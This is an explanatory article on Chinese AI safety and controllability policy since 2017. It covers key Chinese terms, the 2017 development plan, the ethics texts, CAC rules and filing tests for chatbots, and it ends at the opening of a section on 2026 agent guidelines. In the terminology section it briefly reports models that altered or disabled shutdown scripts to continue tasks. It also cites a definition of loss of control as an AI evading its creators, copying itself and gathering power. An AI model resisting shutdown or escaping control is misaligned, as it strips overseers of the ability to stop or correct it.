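# Chinese State Policy on AI Safety and Controllability since 2017

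## Chinese terms for safety and control, and who issues the documents

Chinese state policy on the safety and controllability of artificial intelligence (AI) is set out in plans, laws, technical standards, diplomatic papers and military writings from the ruling Communist Party, the government and the armed forces. The State Council, China's cabinet, established the basic vocabulary in July 2017 with a national plan that aims for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development. The English wording is from DigiChina's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), a translation by a group of China specialists. The wording has hardly changed since. On 9 October 2026 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued opinions on "new quality productive forces", the leadership's term for growth driven by technology. The text, published by the state news agency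 as Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见* (2026), includes an instruction to make AI 安全、可靠、可控 (safe, reliable, controllable).

AI has changed much more since 2017 than the adjectives Chinese policy uses for it. In 2017 the State Council counted voice and image recognition among China's strengths. By September 2026 Chinese standards officials were writing about agents, which are programs that plan a task and use other software to carry it out. None of the three adjectives specifies what is controlled, who controls it or how.

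### Four Chinese terms

*Anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security" in English. It can mean preventing a machine from accidentally injuring people or protecting the state from hackers, foreign powers and political opponents. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, writes "safety/security" where the context leaves the meaning unclear. The cover of the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, uses the word in both senses. The official English translates it as "Safety" in the title and "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. The same document contains a typical official phrase, 发展和安全并重, "equal weight to development and safety".

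Readers often have to infer the meaning of *anquan* from context. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI *anquan* without defining the term. The call appears in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety, biosecurity and, immediately before it, cybersecurity. AI-generated content is covered elsewhere in the decision. Sheehan concluded from this placement that the leaders had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics, though which AI risks they meant remained unclear.

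Elsewhere, *anquan* involves censorship. The word appears twice in the title of a draft national standard for chatbots and similar services. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it once as "cybersecurity" and once as "safety" in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*. CSET's translators warned that the draft deals mainly with output the Party finds objectionable, from pornography and bullying to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

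*Kekong* (可控), "controllable", combines the characters for "can" and "control" and does not specify who has control. The standard phrase, used in the October 2026 opinions, is 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控, "ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum on a July 2026 speech, that "control" in Chinese AI policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Analysts disagree about which of these Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, has in mind.

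*Zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "self-reliant and controllable", describes technology, such as a chip or an operating system, that no foreign government or company can cut off. Translators often write "autonomously controllable", which is misleading because "autonomous" in writing about AI usually describes a machine that acts by itself, whereas here it describes the country. A country could achieve this kind of control over its supply and still fail to make its AI systems controllable. Both kinds of controllability appear in the official summary of an April 2025 Politburo study session, a meeting at which the Party's top leaders hear an expert lecture and Xi gives a speech. According to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi asked for a *zizhu kekong* system of AI hardware and basic software, and several paragraphs later for the "safety, reliability,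 and controllability" of AI.

*Shikong* (失控), "loss of control", is the newest of the four terms in high-level use. TC260 made 防范失控, "preventing loss of control", part of one of the Framework's five governing principles. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines the extreme case as an AI evading its creators' control and gathering resources on its own in order to copy itself and amass power. Chinese officials use the word more loosely. In the 2026 Framework, TC260 applies it to misbehaving agents and to a single robot that fails within a group. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the 2025 version also used "loss of control" for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, where the danger comes from the people who obtain it. The word alone is therefore weak evidence that an official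 is thinking about an AI escaping human control.

### What "controllable" can refer to

Chinese documents attach control to four different objects.

When applied to the behaviour of an AI system, control means that people can direct the system, interrupt it and answer for what it does. TC260 describes models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, and writes that such behaviour challenges the "controllability" (可控性) and "interruptibility" (可中断性) of AI. Developers, operators and users exercise this control through technical means. Sheehan and Singer found that the measures in the 2025 Framework include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

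When the concern is information and social order, control means that the state decides what an AI system may tell the public and the company running the system enforces this. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined a set of standards that require developers to guard against 31 main risks. Violations of "core socialist values", the Party's official moral and political code, come first on the list and include "undermining national unity and social stability". Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. In this sense, a model is out of control if it answers a forbidden question, even if the answer is accurate and does exactly what the user asked.

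**The supply of technology.** *Zizhu kekong* has this sense, which is older than the current interest in AI. After former US National Security Agency contractor Edward Snowden disclosed American surveillance, Chinese lawmakers drafted security legislation that called for "secure and controllable" technology. Legal Business Online reported at the time that this meant products developed in China or products whose makers had released the source code to Chinese inspectors. TC260 now counts foreign export controls, and the loss of chips and software they may cause, among the safety risks of AI.

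A military has to control what its weapons do after launch and the people who launch them. In China, controlling those people is a political task as well as an operational one, because the Party demands that the armed forces be loyal to it. A drone that always obeys its commander gives the military control over the weapon but does not guarantee that the commander obeys the Party.

A system can be safe or controllable in one of these senses but not in others. A chatbot that runs on Chinese chips and avoids every banned topic, for example, may still resist an order to shut down. The senses also appear together under a single heading. CSET found that an earlier standard for generative AI included a long list of content risks and required an assessment of the supply chain behind the models.

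### Who issues the documents

An official sentence about control may bind every company in China or none of them, depending on the body that issued it.

| Kind of document | Issuer | Force inside China |
|---|---|---|
| Plans, opinions, decisions of Party plenums | Party Central Committee, State Council, or both | Political direction to ministries and provinces; others must turn it into rules |
| Laws | National People's Congress and its Standing Committee | Binding, with penalties |
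| Regulations on algorithms and AI services | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), often with ministries | Binding on the companies they cover |
| National standards | TC260 drafts; the state standards authorities issue | Mandatory or recommended; regulators use them as tests |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | TC260, under CAC guidance | Guidance |
| Position papers on AI | Foreign ministry | Diplomatic commitments at most |
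| Statements by spokespeople | Defence ministry | Official public position; no orders to troops |
| Articles in the PLA Daily | The military's newspaper | Approved discussion; no orders to troops |

These documents tend to repeat earlier wording with little change. In April 2025 Xi called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. TC260 included the same three items in the Framework in September 2026, and the Central Committee and State Council repeated them in October. Samm Sacks of New America attended the Shanghai conference in July 2026 and, writing for DigiChina, described leaders' speeches there as guidance that companies interpret and may gain from following. Companies' binding obligations are set out in laws and regulations.

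The National People's Congress is the national legislature, and its Standing Committee passes most laws between the yearly sessions. According to *Rationale behind Cybersecurity Law revision*, the committee amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, partly to accommodate the rapid development of AI. Detailed obligations more often come from the CAC, the internet and content regulator, which is both a state agency and a Party office. Its first two sets of AI rules covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images, sound or video. Companies had to carry out *anquan* evaluations of their algorithms, which Sheehan found were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' economic and social rights.

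It is harder to say how binding national standards are. Chinese law divides them into mandatory and recommended standards, but a regulator can give a recommended standard practical force by using it as the test for a licence or a filing. CSET's translators doubted that the state could enforce the stricter provisions of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the final version of the chatbot standard, on firms that compete fiercely and release new models quickly. China Media Project takes the standards more seriously, because a developer must file a model with the CAC and meet its standards before a legal launch. The two judgements are compatible, because a regulator can test a chatbot's answers to political questions before launch much more easily than it can check whether a developer had permission for every copyrighted work in the training data.

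TC260 has published a version of the AI Safety Governance Framework each September since 2024. The Framework has less formal force than a standard. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview on state television, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng agreed that it is not compulsory and called it a yardstick (标尺) that regulators can measure a company against. It is also a source of later standards. TC260 drafted a plan for a system of AI standards four months after the first version, and ten days after the second it invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect China to turn guidance into binding requirements much faster.

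Analysts disagree about what "AI safety" means in China, largely because they read different kinds of document, some binding and some not. Sheehan sees growing Chinese concern about catastrophic risks. China Media Project responds that the state's first priority is political control and that Western observers imagine a convergence. Sheehan and Singer wrote in October 2025 that control over politically sensitive content had been the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and they found the fuller treatment of loss of control in the nonbinding Framework.

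Documents that China issues for foreign audiences do not bind Chinese companies, but they can lead to domestic ones. In October 2023, Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles for other governments. TC260 wrote the Framework to implement it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. It did not test models itself, though several member institutions did.

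### The armed forces

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Communist Party and takes its orders from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The State Council does not command it, and the defence ministry, which is part of the State Council, deals with foreign militaries and the press.

A defence ministry spokesperson speaks for China in public but does not command any military units. The PLA Daily (解放军报) is the Central Military Commission's newspaper, and officers and military academics use it to argue about future war. Its editors answer to the military leadership, so its articles show what officers are allowed to argue in print. They are poor evidence of what the PLA has ordered, since most operational doctrine is secret. Many of the articles concern intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), the PLA's term for war in which AI shapes weapons, intelligence and command. The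 PLA places it after two earlier stages: mechanized war, fought with tanks, ships and aircraft, and informatized war, in which networks connect sensors, commanders and weapons.

### Western terms

"AI safety" has no single meaning in English either. Sheehan uses it for the concern that future systems could become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Singer and colleagues found that some of the government institutes with "AI safety" in their names work mainly on privacy, bias and harmful content, while others work on attacks against infrastructure or the loss of control over advanced systems. Researchers treat loss of control as a separate subject, with its own heading in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international agenda. The English term usually excludes the security of a government against its critics, which *anquan* readily includes.

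Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Whether a model is aligned does not determine whether an operator can switch it off. Chinese officials also use the term, translated as 对齐. TC260 warns that a model with too little "safety alignment" (安全对齐) in training will not learn safety rules, and this use of the term is close to the Western one. It also warns that false or biased training data can disturb a model's "values alignment" and lead it to produce illegal information. In China illegal information includes political speech, so the second warning concerns information and social order as much as the model's behaviour.

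The phrase "human judgment over the use of force" comes from American weapons policy. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012, required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of such judgment. The word "appropriate" allows a weapon to pick its own targets, provided that a person made a considered decision to use it in those circumstances. Chinese texts more often use "human control", which can require more, such as the ability to halt the weapon after launch. Governments disagree about how much it requires.

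## The 2017 development plan and the ethics texts that followed

The State Council completed its New Generation AI Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. China Justice Observer's *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)*, an entry in a database of Chinese law, classes the plan as government policy and lists it as still valid. It is mainly an industrial plan, and most of it covers research topics, chips, robots, and smart farms, hospitals and courts. The measures on supervision are in the fifth of its six parts, alongside tax incentives, patents and job training.

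The plan's translators cautioned readers about documents of this kind in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), an analysis published alongside the English text. Rogier Creemers compared the plan to a wish list for Santa Claus and observed that its drafters had included some terms only to placate parts of the bureaucracy. But he thought it would be a mistake to dismiss such plans, because officials spend political capital drafting them and considerable resources carrying them out.

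In the same analysis, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster wrote that the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence, was behind the plan. The State Council put the office that implements the plan inside that ministry and gave the lead on AI law and regulation to a leading group for science and technology reform. A different and sometimes competing group oversaw the CAC. This division probably helps explain why the science ministry's side produced ethics texts without penalties, while the CAC took the lead on binding rules for algorithms and chatbots.

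### Targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

The State Council set goals for three dates, with a figure for the AI industry itself and another for the industries around it.

| Date | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law, ethics and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's most advanced | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
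| 2025 | Some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First system of AI laws and regulations, ethical norms and policies; capabilities for AI safety assessment and control |
| 2030 | World-leading overall; China is the world's main AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | A more complete system of laws and regulations, ethical norms and policies |

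Safety assessment appears only among the goals for 2025, in the phrase 安全评估和管控能力 ("safety assessment and control capacity"). The word for control here is *guankong* (管控), which joins "manage" to "control" and describes something a supervisor does, whereas *kekong* describes a quality of a technology. So the goal is a capacity that regulators, and perhaps companies, would have. The State Council did not specify who would have this capacity or how to measure it.

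In December 2017 the industry ministry issued a three-year action plan to carry out the State Council's plan, and it shows even more clearly that the industrial goals were measurable and the safety goals were not. According to DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* (2018), the ministry wanted Chinese speech recognition to reach an average accuracy of 96 percent by 2020, and stabilizers on consumer drones to reach a precision of 0.005 degrees. On safety, it asked for an "initial framework" of standards, testing and security assurance.

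### "Safe, reliable, and controllable"

In a paragraph of the 2017 plan on the uncertainties of AI, the State Council called AI a disruptive technology that might change employment, disrupt law and social ethics, violate personal privacy, and challenge the norms of international relations. DigiChina's translation has "social theories" instead of social ethics, but the Chinese text reads 社会伦理, which means social ethics. The State Council expected far-reaching effects on government, economic security, social stability and global governance. It concluded that China should therefore develop AI vigorously while also acting to "minimize risk, and ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI".

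None of the four troubles involves a machine that resists its operators. The State Council came closest to that idea in a sentence proposing joint international study of "robot alienation" (机器人异化), a term that suggests robots becoming foreign or hostile to their makers. It did not define the term or attach any measure to it beyond research and cooperation.

In the Chinese sentence, the three adjectives modify "development" (发展), so the way the technology develops and spreads has to stay controllable, which is a matter for planners and regulators. The plan uses *kekong* twice more, with similarly broad objects. The State Council wanted AI applications to be "secure and controllable" and supervision to keep AI development within "secure and controllable" bounds. The plan never uses the word to describe whether an operator can stop a particular machine.

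The State Council saw AI as both a possible threat to social stability and a way to protect it. Just before the paragraph on risks, it praised AI's capacity to detect changes in the thinking and psychology of groups, and called its role in maintaining stability irreplaceable. It also proposed an intelligent system of monitoring, early warning and control for public security, with video analysis and biometric identification for the police. In this system, AI would be a means of controlling the population. Elsa Kania, another of the translators, noted that Chinese authorities were already using facial recognition to find criminals and dissidents.

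### The supervision measures

The fifth part of the plan lists its measures on law, standards and supervision under three headings. Most of these measures concern how AI systems behave.

| Measure | What it would control |
|---|---|
| Research on civil and criminal liability; a system for tracing faults and holding people accountable | Behaviour of AI systems, through the people who answer for them |
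| Safety regulations, beginning with self-driving vehicles and service robots | Behaviour of AI systems |
| Codes of conduct for designers; assessment of hazards; solutions for emergencies | Behaviour of AI systems |
| Technical standards, including cybersecurity and privacy | Behaviour of AI systems, and their protection from attack |
| Research on the effects of AI on national security and state secrets; monitoring and early warning | Information and social order |
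| Two-level supervision: accountability for design, oversight of use | Behaviour of AI systems, and what companies do with them |
| Self-discipline by industry; punishment for abuse of data, violations of privacy and unethical conduct | Conduct of companies; partly information and social order |
| Test methods, shared test platforms and safety certification | Behaviour of AI systems |

The two-level structure is the most developed of these ideas. Supervisors would follow an AI product from the design of its algorithm through development to use. They would examine its complexity, uncertainty and interpretability, or how well a person can understand why it produces a given result. The State Council did not, however, ask that a person be able to interrupt a running system.

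In the name of the monitoring and early-warning mechanism, *anquan* more likely refers to the security of the state than to dangerous behaviour by AI, because the mechanism appears in a sentence about national security and the protection of secrets. The State Council named employment as the near-term concern for supervisors and social ethics as the long-term one.

The 2017 plan contains no measure limiting what an AI system may tell the public. Machines that could converse fluently on any subject did not yet exist, and AI rules covered the censorship of their answers only later.

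The plan also omits control over supply and does not use the phrase *zizhu kekong*. The State Council admitted that China lagged in high-end chips, core algorithms and basic software, and prescribed research programmes, recruitment from abroad and foreign acquisitions. Kania predicted that the acquisitions would cause friction, and mentioned an American debate about widening the government's review of Chinese investment. The State Council treated dependence on foreign technology as an industrial weakness, not yet as a safety risk.

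### Command decisions, war-gaming and equipment

Defence is a theme throughout the plan. The State Council described the plan's main line as the deep integration of AI with the economy, society and national defence. It expected AI to be widely used in defence by 2025 and instructed civilian research platforms to share their resources with the military.

The plan also covers military-civil fusion (军民融合), the national strategy for sharing technology and resources between the civilian economy and the armed forces. The State Council wanted regular channels between universities, research institutes, companies and the defence industry. AI was to strongly support command decisions, war-gaming (军事推演, which the translators rendered as "military deduction") and defence equipment. Civilian researchers would join major defence projects, and AI technologies of all kinds would be "quickly embedded" in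 defence innovation.

Neither *anquan* nor *kekong* appears in this passage. Elsewhere, the plan uses "human in the loop" (人在回路), a phrase common in debates about autonomous weapons, for research on driving software and on systems that combine human and machine intelligence. The plan does not require a person to approve what a military system does.

The 2017 plan offers only weak support for the argument that its safety language covers the armed forces. The State Council called for safe, reliable and controllable development of AI without exempting any use, and it asked for common technical standards for military and civilian AI, which could extend safety requirements from one to the other. But the supervision measures suit companies that sell products, and the plan treats common standards as a way of sharing technology.

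The omission is still poor evidence about the PLA's own rules, because the Central Military Commission would issue any order on the safety of weapons. The passage does show that the civilian government publicly promoted AI for command without attaching the conditions it had set for AI in general. Creemers thought that foreign observers exaggerated the military side of the plan, which was one goal among others such as containing the cost of healthcare for an ageing population. Kania expected the PLA to draw on civilian advances but doubted that moving them into military use would be straightforward.

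### The 2019 governance principles

The State Council had wanted the first ethical norms by 2020. In February 2019 the office in charge of the plan set up an expert committee on AI governance. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019) described this as an attempt to address the legal and ethical issues of using AI. On 17 June the committee published eight principles for "responsible AI": harmony, fairness, sharing, privacy, safety and controllability, responsibility, cooperation, and "agile governance", which means adjusting rules as the technology changes.

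The committee repeated the State Council's slogan without the word "development", so the adjectives now describe AI itself. In the Chinese text of the principles, the aim is 确保人工智能安全可靠可控, "ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable". The Central Committee and State Council used the same wording, with different punctuation, in October 2026.

The fifth principle, 安全可控, gives the word *kekong* a technical meaning. The committee wrote that AI systems should continuously improve their transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability, and gradually become auditable, traceable and worthy of trust. They should also become more robust and better able to withstand interference. Controllability is now a system property that engineers can increase by degrees. However, the principle sets no required level or deadline, so a company could satisfy it by making almost any improvement.

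The fifth principle ends by repeating, word for word, the State Council's 2025 goal of forming capabilities for safety assessment and *guankong*. English readers can easily miss the repetition because DigiChina translated *guankong* as "control" in the 2017 plan but as "management" in *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019). DigiChina also translated the principle's name as "Secure/safe and controllable" to preserve both meanings of *anquan*. The official English version, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), uses "Safety and Controllability" and "control capacities".

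The committee said that people should have a say over their personal data and learn about possible risks, and that developers and users should be accountable for harm. It created no duty to let people intervene in a system or switch it off. On future systems, the committee went further than the State Council had with its reference to "robot alienation" by calling, in its eighth principle, for continuing research on the potential risks of more advanced AI, so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity.

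### The 2021 ethical norms

The same committee issued a longer text on 25 September 2021. Its stated purpose was to carry out the 2017 plan and set out the 2019 principles in more detail. Its 25 articles contain six basic norms and 18 specific ones for managing, developing, supplying and using AI. One of the basic norms is named "controllable and trustworthy" (可控可信), which replaces "safe and controllable", and *anquan* appears instead in articles on privacy, design and national security.

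Under this norm, humans have full power to make their own decisions. They may accept or refuse an AI service, and may leave an interaction or halt an AI system at any time. AI must be "always under human control", in the translation by CSET, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). CSET translates the verb for halting a system as "terminate", but 中止 more exactly means to break off or suspend, so the right extends to a pause. Neither the 2017 plan nor the 2019 principles contain anything like this right.

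The committee assigned the right to "humans" (人类) without specifying which ones. Any customer can refuse a service or leave a conversation, but closing a chatbot does not stop the servers that run it. The right to halt a whole system could belong to the user, the company, a regulator or all three, and their wishes may conflict.

Duties for particular groups appear in the later articles, and they are weaker than the general right.

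- Developers should improve controllability in the design and use of algorithms, along with transparency and resistance to interference (Article 12).
- Suppliers should give users simple ways to choose or leave an AI mode (Article 16).
- Suppliers should also monitor their systems, prepare emergency mechanisms and stand ready to help "relevant parties" intervene in accordance with law and regulations (Article 17).

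Article 17 comes closest to requiring an off switch. It assumes that someone can intervene but does not require suppliers to design systems so that intervention will work. This omission matters more for systems that can act on their own than for the recommendation feeds and face scanners of 2021.

The norms also aim to control social order, and Article 20 forbids using AI to endanger national security, public security or safety in production, or to harm the public interest. Some of the norms apply to officials. Article 7 prohibits those who manage AI from misusing their power to violate the rights of people and organizations. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* stressed the rights of users and connected the norms to Beijing's campaign to rein in large technology companies. Article 14, which bars companies from using monopolies over data and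 platforms to disrupt competition, supports that connection.

CSET noted that the norms include no means of enforcement and no punishments. According to the Chinese text, government departments, companies and universities "may" write more detailed rules based on the norms, and the committee interprets the norms. The norms apply to people and institutions that manage, develop, supply or use AI. The committee neither mentioned nor exempted the armed forces, and it had no authority over them.

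### The 2025 goals at the end of 2025

In March 2026 the minister of industry and information technology put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the State Council's goal for the year and above its goal for 2030. CAICT, a state research institute, gives a matching forecast for 2025 and a figure of over 900 billion yuan for 2024 in its *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）*. The comparison with the State Council's goals is loose because the council did not define the "core" industry in 2017.

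The goal for law is harder to judge. China had no general AI law at the end of 2025. According to Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025), the State Council listed a draft AI law for submission to the legislature in its 2023 and 2024 work plans, then replaced it in 2025 with a vaguer promise to advance legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. Scholars had meanwhile written their own drafts, which had no official standing. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences prepared the one in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* (2023). *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, by another group that included Zhang and Yang, proposed rules on liability and copyright.

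Lawmakers instead added a single article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The first draft of the amendment, in September 2025, did not mention AI, and Caixin reported that the article was added after suggestions from legislators and the public. The new Article 20, which HKU's *China AI Governance Triangle* gives in English, commits the state to support research on algorithms, build data and computing resources, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision. Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime to Address AI* found no detailed proposals or means of implementation in the article. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2026, just after the target year of 2025.

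On a looser reading, China met the goal through regulations and amendments to existing laws. The State Council had asked only for the "initial establishment" of laws *and* regulations, and by 2025 the CAC had binding regulations on algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. The lawyer Zhang Yanlai told Caixin that adding AI clauses to existing laws was more practical while a comprehensive law was not ready. Ethics rules with a formal review procedure came later, when the industry ministry and other departments released trial measures on 2 April 2026, according to *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (2026), a blog post with a machine translation of the text.

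Safety assessment was taking place on a large scale by then. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counted 748 generative AI services that had completed national filing with the CAC by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. In the last week of December, the market regulator announced that China's first series of national standards for large models had come into force, setting requirements for performance, safety and service. Xinhua reported that evaluators had used the accompanying tools for more than a thousand assessments, with over 950,000 calls to models, and had helped nearly 30 developers improve their products. The evaluators found shared problems, including hallucination (a model's tendency to invent facts) and content safety.

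The other half of the goal, *guankong*, had advanced unevenly. The CAC could use the filing system to keep a chatbot off the market if its answers failed the test. At the end of 2025, the most detailed official guidance on AI systems that ignore an order to stop was in the nonbinding AI Safety Governance Framework.

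## Rules for algorithms, chatbots and agents

The CAC's power to keep a chatbot off the market comes from three regulations that it issued with other agencies between December 2021 and July 2023. They cover recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (the official term for generated or altered text, sound and images, including deepfakes) and generative AI. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) translated the algorithm rules as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has English texts of the other two, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) and *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

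### Coverage, filing and penalties

| | Recommendation algorithms | Deep synthesis | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 March 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 15 August 2023 |
| Who must comply | Online services that use algorithms to recommend, rank, filter or generate information, or to dispatch workers | Services that generate or alter text, sound, images, video or virtual scenes, and the firms that supply their technology | Services that generate content for the public in mainland China |
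| Filing and testing | Influential services file within 10 working days of starting and undergo a security assessment | The same duties, plus an assessment of tools that edit faces or voices or that may affect national security or the nation's image | Influential services undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms |
| Banned content | Anything illegal; fake news | Anything illegal; fake news; harm to the nation's image | Incitement to subversion or separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, false and harmful information |
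| Penalty | Warning and order to correct; in grave cases, suspension of updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Penalties from other laws; regulators can also have a firm suspend updates or new registrations | Penalties from other laws; where those are silent, a warning and order to correct, then suspension of the service |

"Influential" in the table is shorthand for wording that appears in all three regulations. A service has to file if it has "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization", which roughly means that people could use it to shape opinion or to organize. Regulators therefore classify a service by its effect on the public rather than by its model's capabilities. The generative AI measures also exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use a model without offering it to the mainland public, so a company could train a very capable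 model and run it internally for months without filing under those measures.

The largest fine under the algorithm rules is about $14,000, which is negligible for a big platform. Suspension is the serious threat because it cuts off users and income.

Under the algorithm rules, platforms must spread "positive energy", the Party's phrase for uplifting content, and give prominence to "mainstream value orientations" on front pages, trending lists and pop-up windows. The rules also forbid platforms to manipulate search rankings or trending topics to influence public opinion. Together, these articles move the choice of what to promote from the company to the state. Five weeks after the rules took effect, the CAC began a campaign to enforce them. DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the 'Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms' Special Action* (2022) lists core socialist values and national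 security among the campaign's aims.

Other articles let users switch off personalized recommendations and delete the tags a platform has attached to them. Platforms may not design algorithms that lead people into addiction or excessive spending, and platforms that dispatch workers must protect those workers' pay and rest.

Article 7 of the deep synthesis rules requires providers to have "safe and controllable [*kekong*] technical safeguard measures". The phrase comes at the end of a list of required systems for registering users, reviewing what they publish, protecting data and preventing fraud. Providers must also verify users' real identities, review both what users enter and what the system produces, and keep logs. These duties mostly concern control over users and content, so a provider could meet them with a model that often ignores instructions, as long as a filter caught the illegal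 output.

The CAC's draft rules for generative AI were stricter than the final version. *Move fast, but obey the rules*, a February 2026 New York Times article carried by The Star, reports that the draft required all training data to comply with the state's information controls and reflect core socialist values. Chinese developers were then training on material from the wider internet, including Reddit and Wikipedia, and the rule would have set them back by months. In the final version, the information controls apply to a model's output to the public. The remaining requirements for training data are looser, such as using lawful sources and taking "effective measures" to improve accuracy and diversity.

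### Launching a public chatbot

Under the generative AI measures, a company that wants to open a chatbot to the public must have people's consent, or another legal basis, to use their personal information as training data, and it may not infringe copyright. If it employs people to label data, it must give them clear rules and training and spot-check their work.

TC260's chatbot standard sets numerical tests, which the measures do not. Under the 2024 version, a developer must reject a data source if more than 5 percent of it is illegal or harmful. Staff then inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole collection, and at least 96 percent must pass.

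The company then conducts a security assessment itself or commissions one from outside. Testers put at least 1,000 questions from the company's question bank to the model, and 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also decline at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to decline, and no more than 5 percent of a separate set that it ought to answer. The second set includes ordinary questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a chatbot that refused all political questions would fail.

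The company then takes its results to the local CAC office. If it built its own model, it needs a filing (备案) with the national CAC. If it only calls a model that another firm has already filed, it needs a simpler registration (登记) with the local office. For chatbots, filing works as a licence, since China Media Project found that a developer has to complete it before launching legally. In the text of the 2022 rules, filing resembles a notification, because a company files after it starts the service and the CAC has 30 working days to issue a number if the papers are complete.

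According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications or features had completed registration by 31 October 2026. Four months earlier, the totals were 988 and 598, as reported in Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Filings rose by 26 percent and registrations by about 60 percent. As more products reuse a model that is already on file, more of the market depends on tests that someone else ran on that model. The CAC does not publish the number of applications it rejects, so outsiders cannot calculate the pass rate.

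Once the chatbot is running, the company must display the name of the model and its filing or registration number. App stores must check the filings and assessments of deep synthesis services and remove any service that breaks the rules.

If a user coaxes a chatbot into writing a separatist slogan, the company running it must stop the output, remove it, correct the model, for example by further training, and report the incident. If the user did this to break the law, the company must also restrict or close the account and keep the records. Regulators can demand an explanation of where the training data came from, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works. They can order corrections and, if the company refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. The Star reported that when the developer Zhipu AI filed to list in Hong Kong, it warned investors that regulators might not always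 find it compliant, with "significant legal, financial and operational consequences".

### Labels and the Cybersecurity Law

The deep synthesis rules already required visible labels on content that could mislead people, such as cloned voices and swapped faces, and prohibited anyone from removing them. In March 2025 the CAC and three other agencies issued fuller labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September that year. Services must now add a visible label to generated content and a hidden one to the file's metadata. Platforms where people post the file must check for the hidden label and warn viewers. Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy, traces the filing duty in the labelling measures to the 2022 algorithm rules.

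Labels help readers recognize fakes and help investigators trace them, but they don't affect how a model behaves. The labeling requirement does show that regulators can require developers to build a technical feature into every product. A requirement for activity logs or a stop function would have to work the same way.

The new AI article in the Cybersecurity Law affects companies less directly because it sets no specific duties for developers. The law's other provisions matter more to the Shanghai company because they supply some of the penalties for violating the generative AI measures.

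### The May 2026 guidelines on agents

An agent can delete files, send messages or spend money without writing anything a censor would object to, so filtering a chatbot's words does not cover what an agent does. On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) and the industry ministry issued "implementation opinions" on agents. An English notice published by China's State Council gives their definition of agents as systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution".

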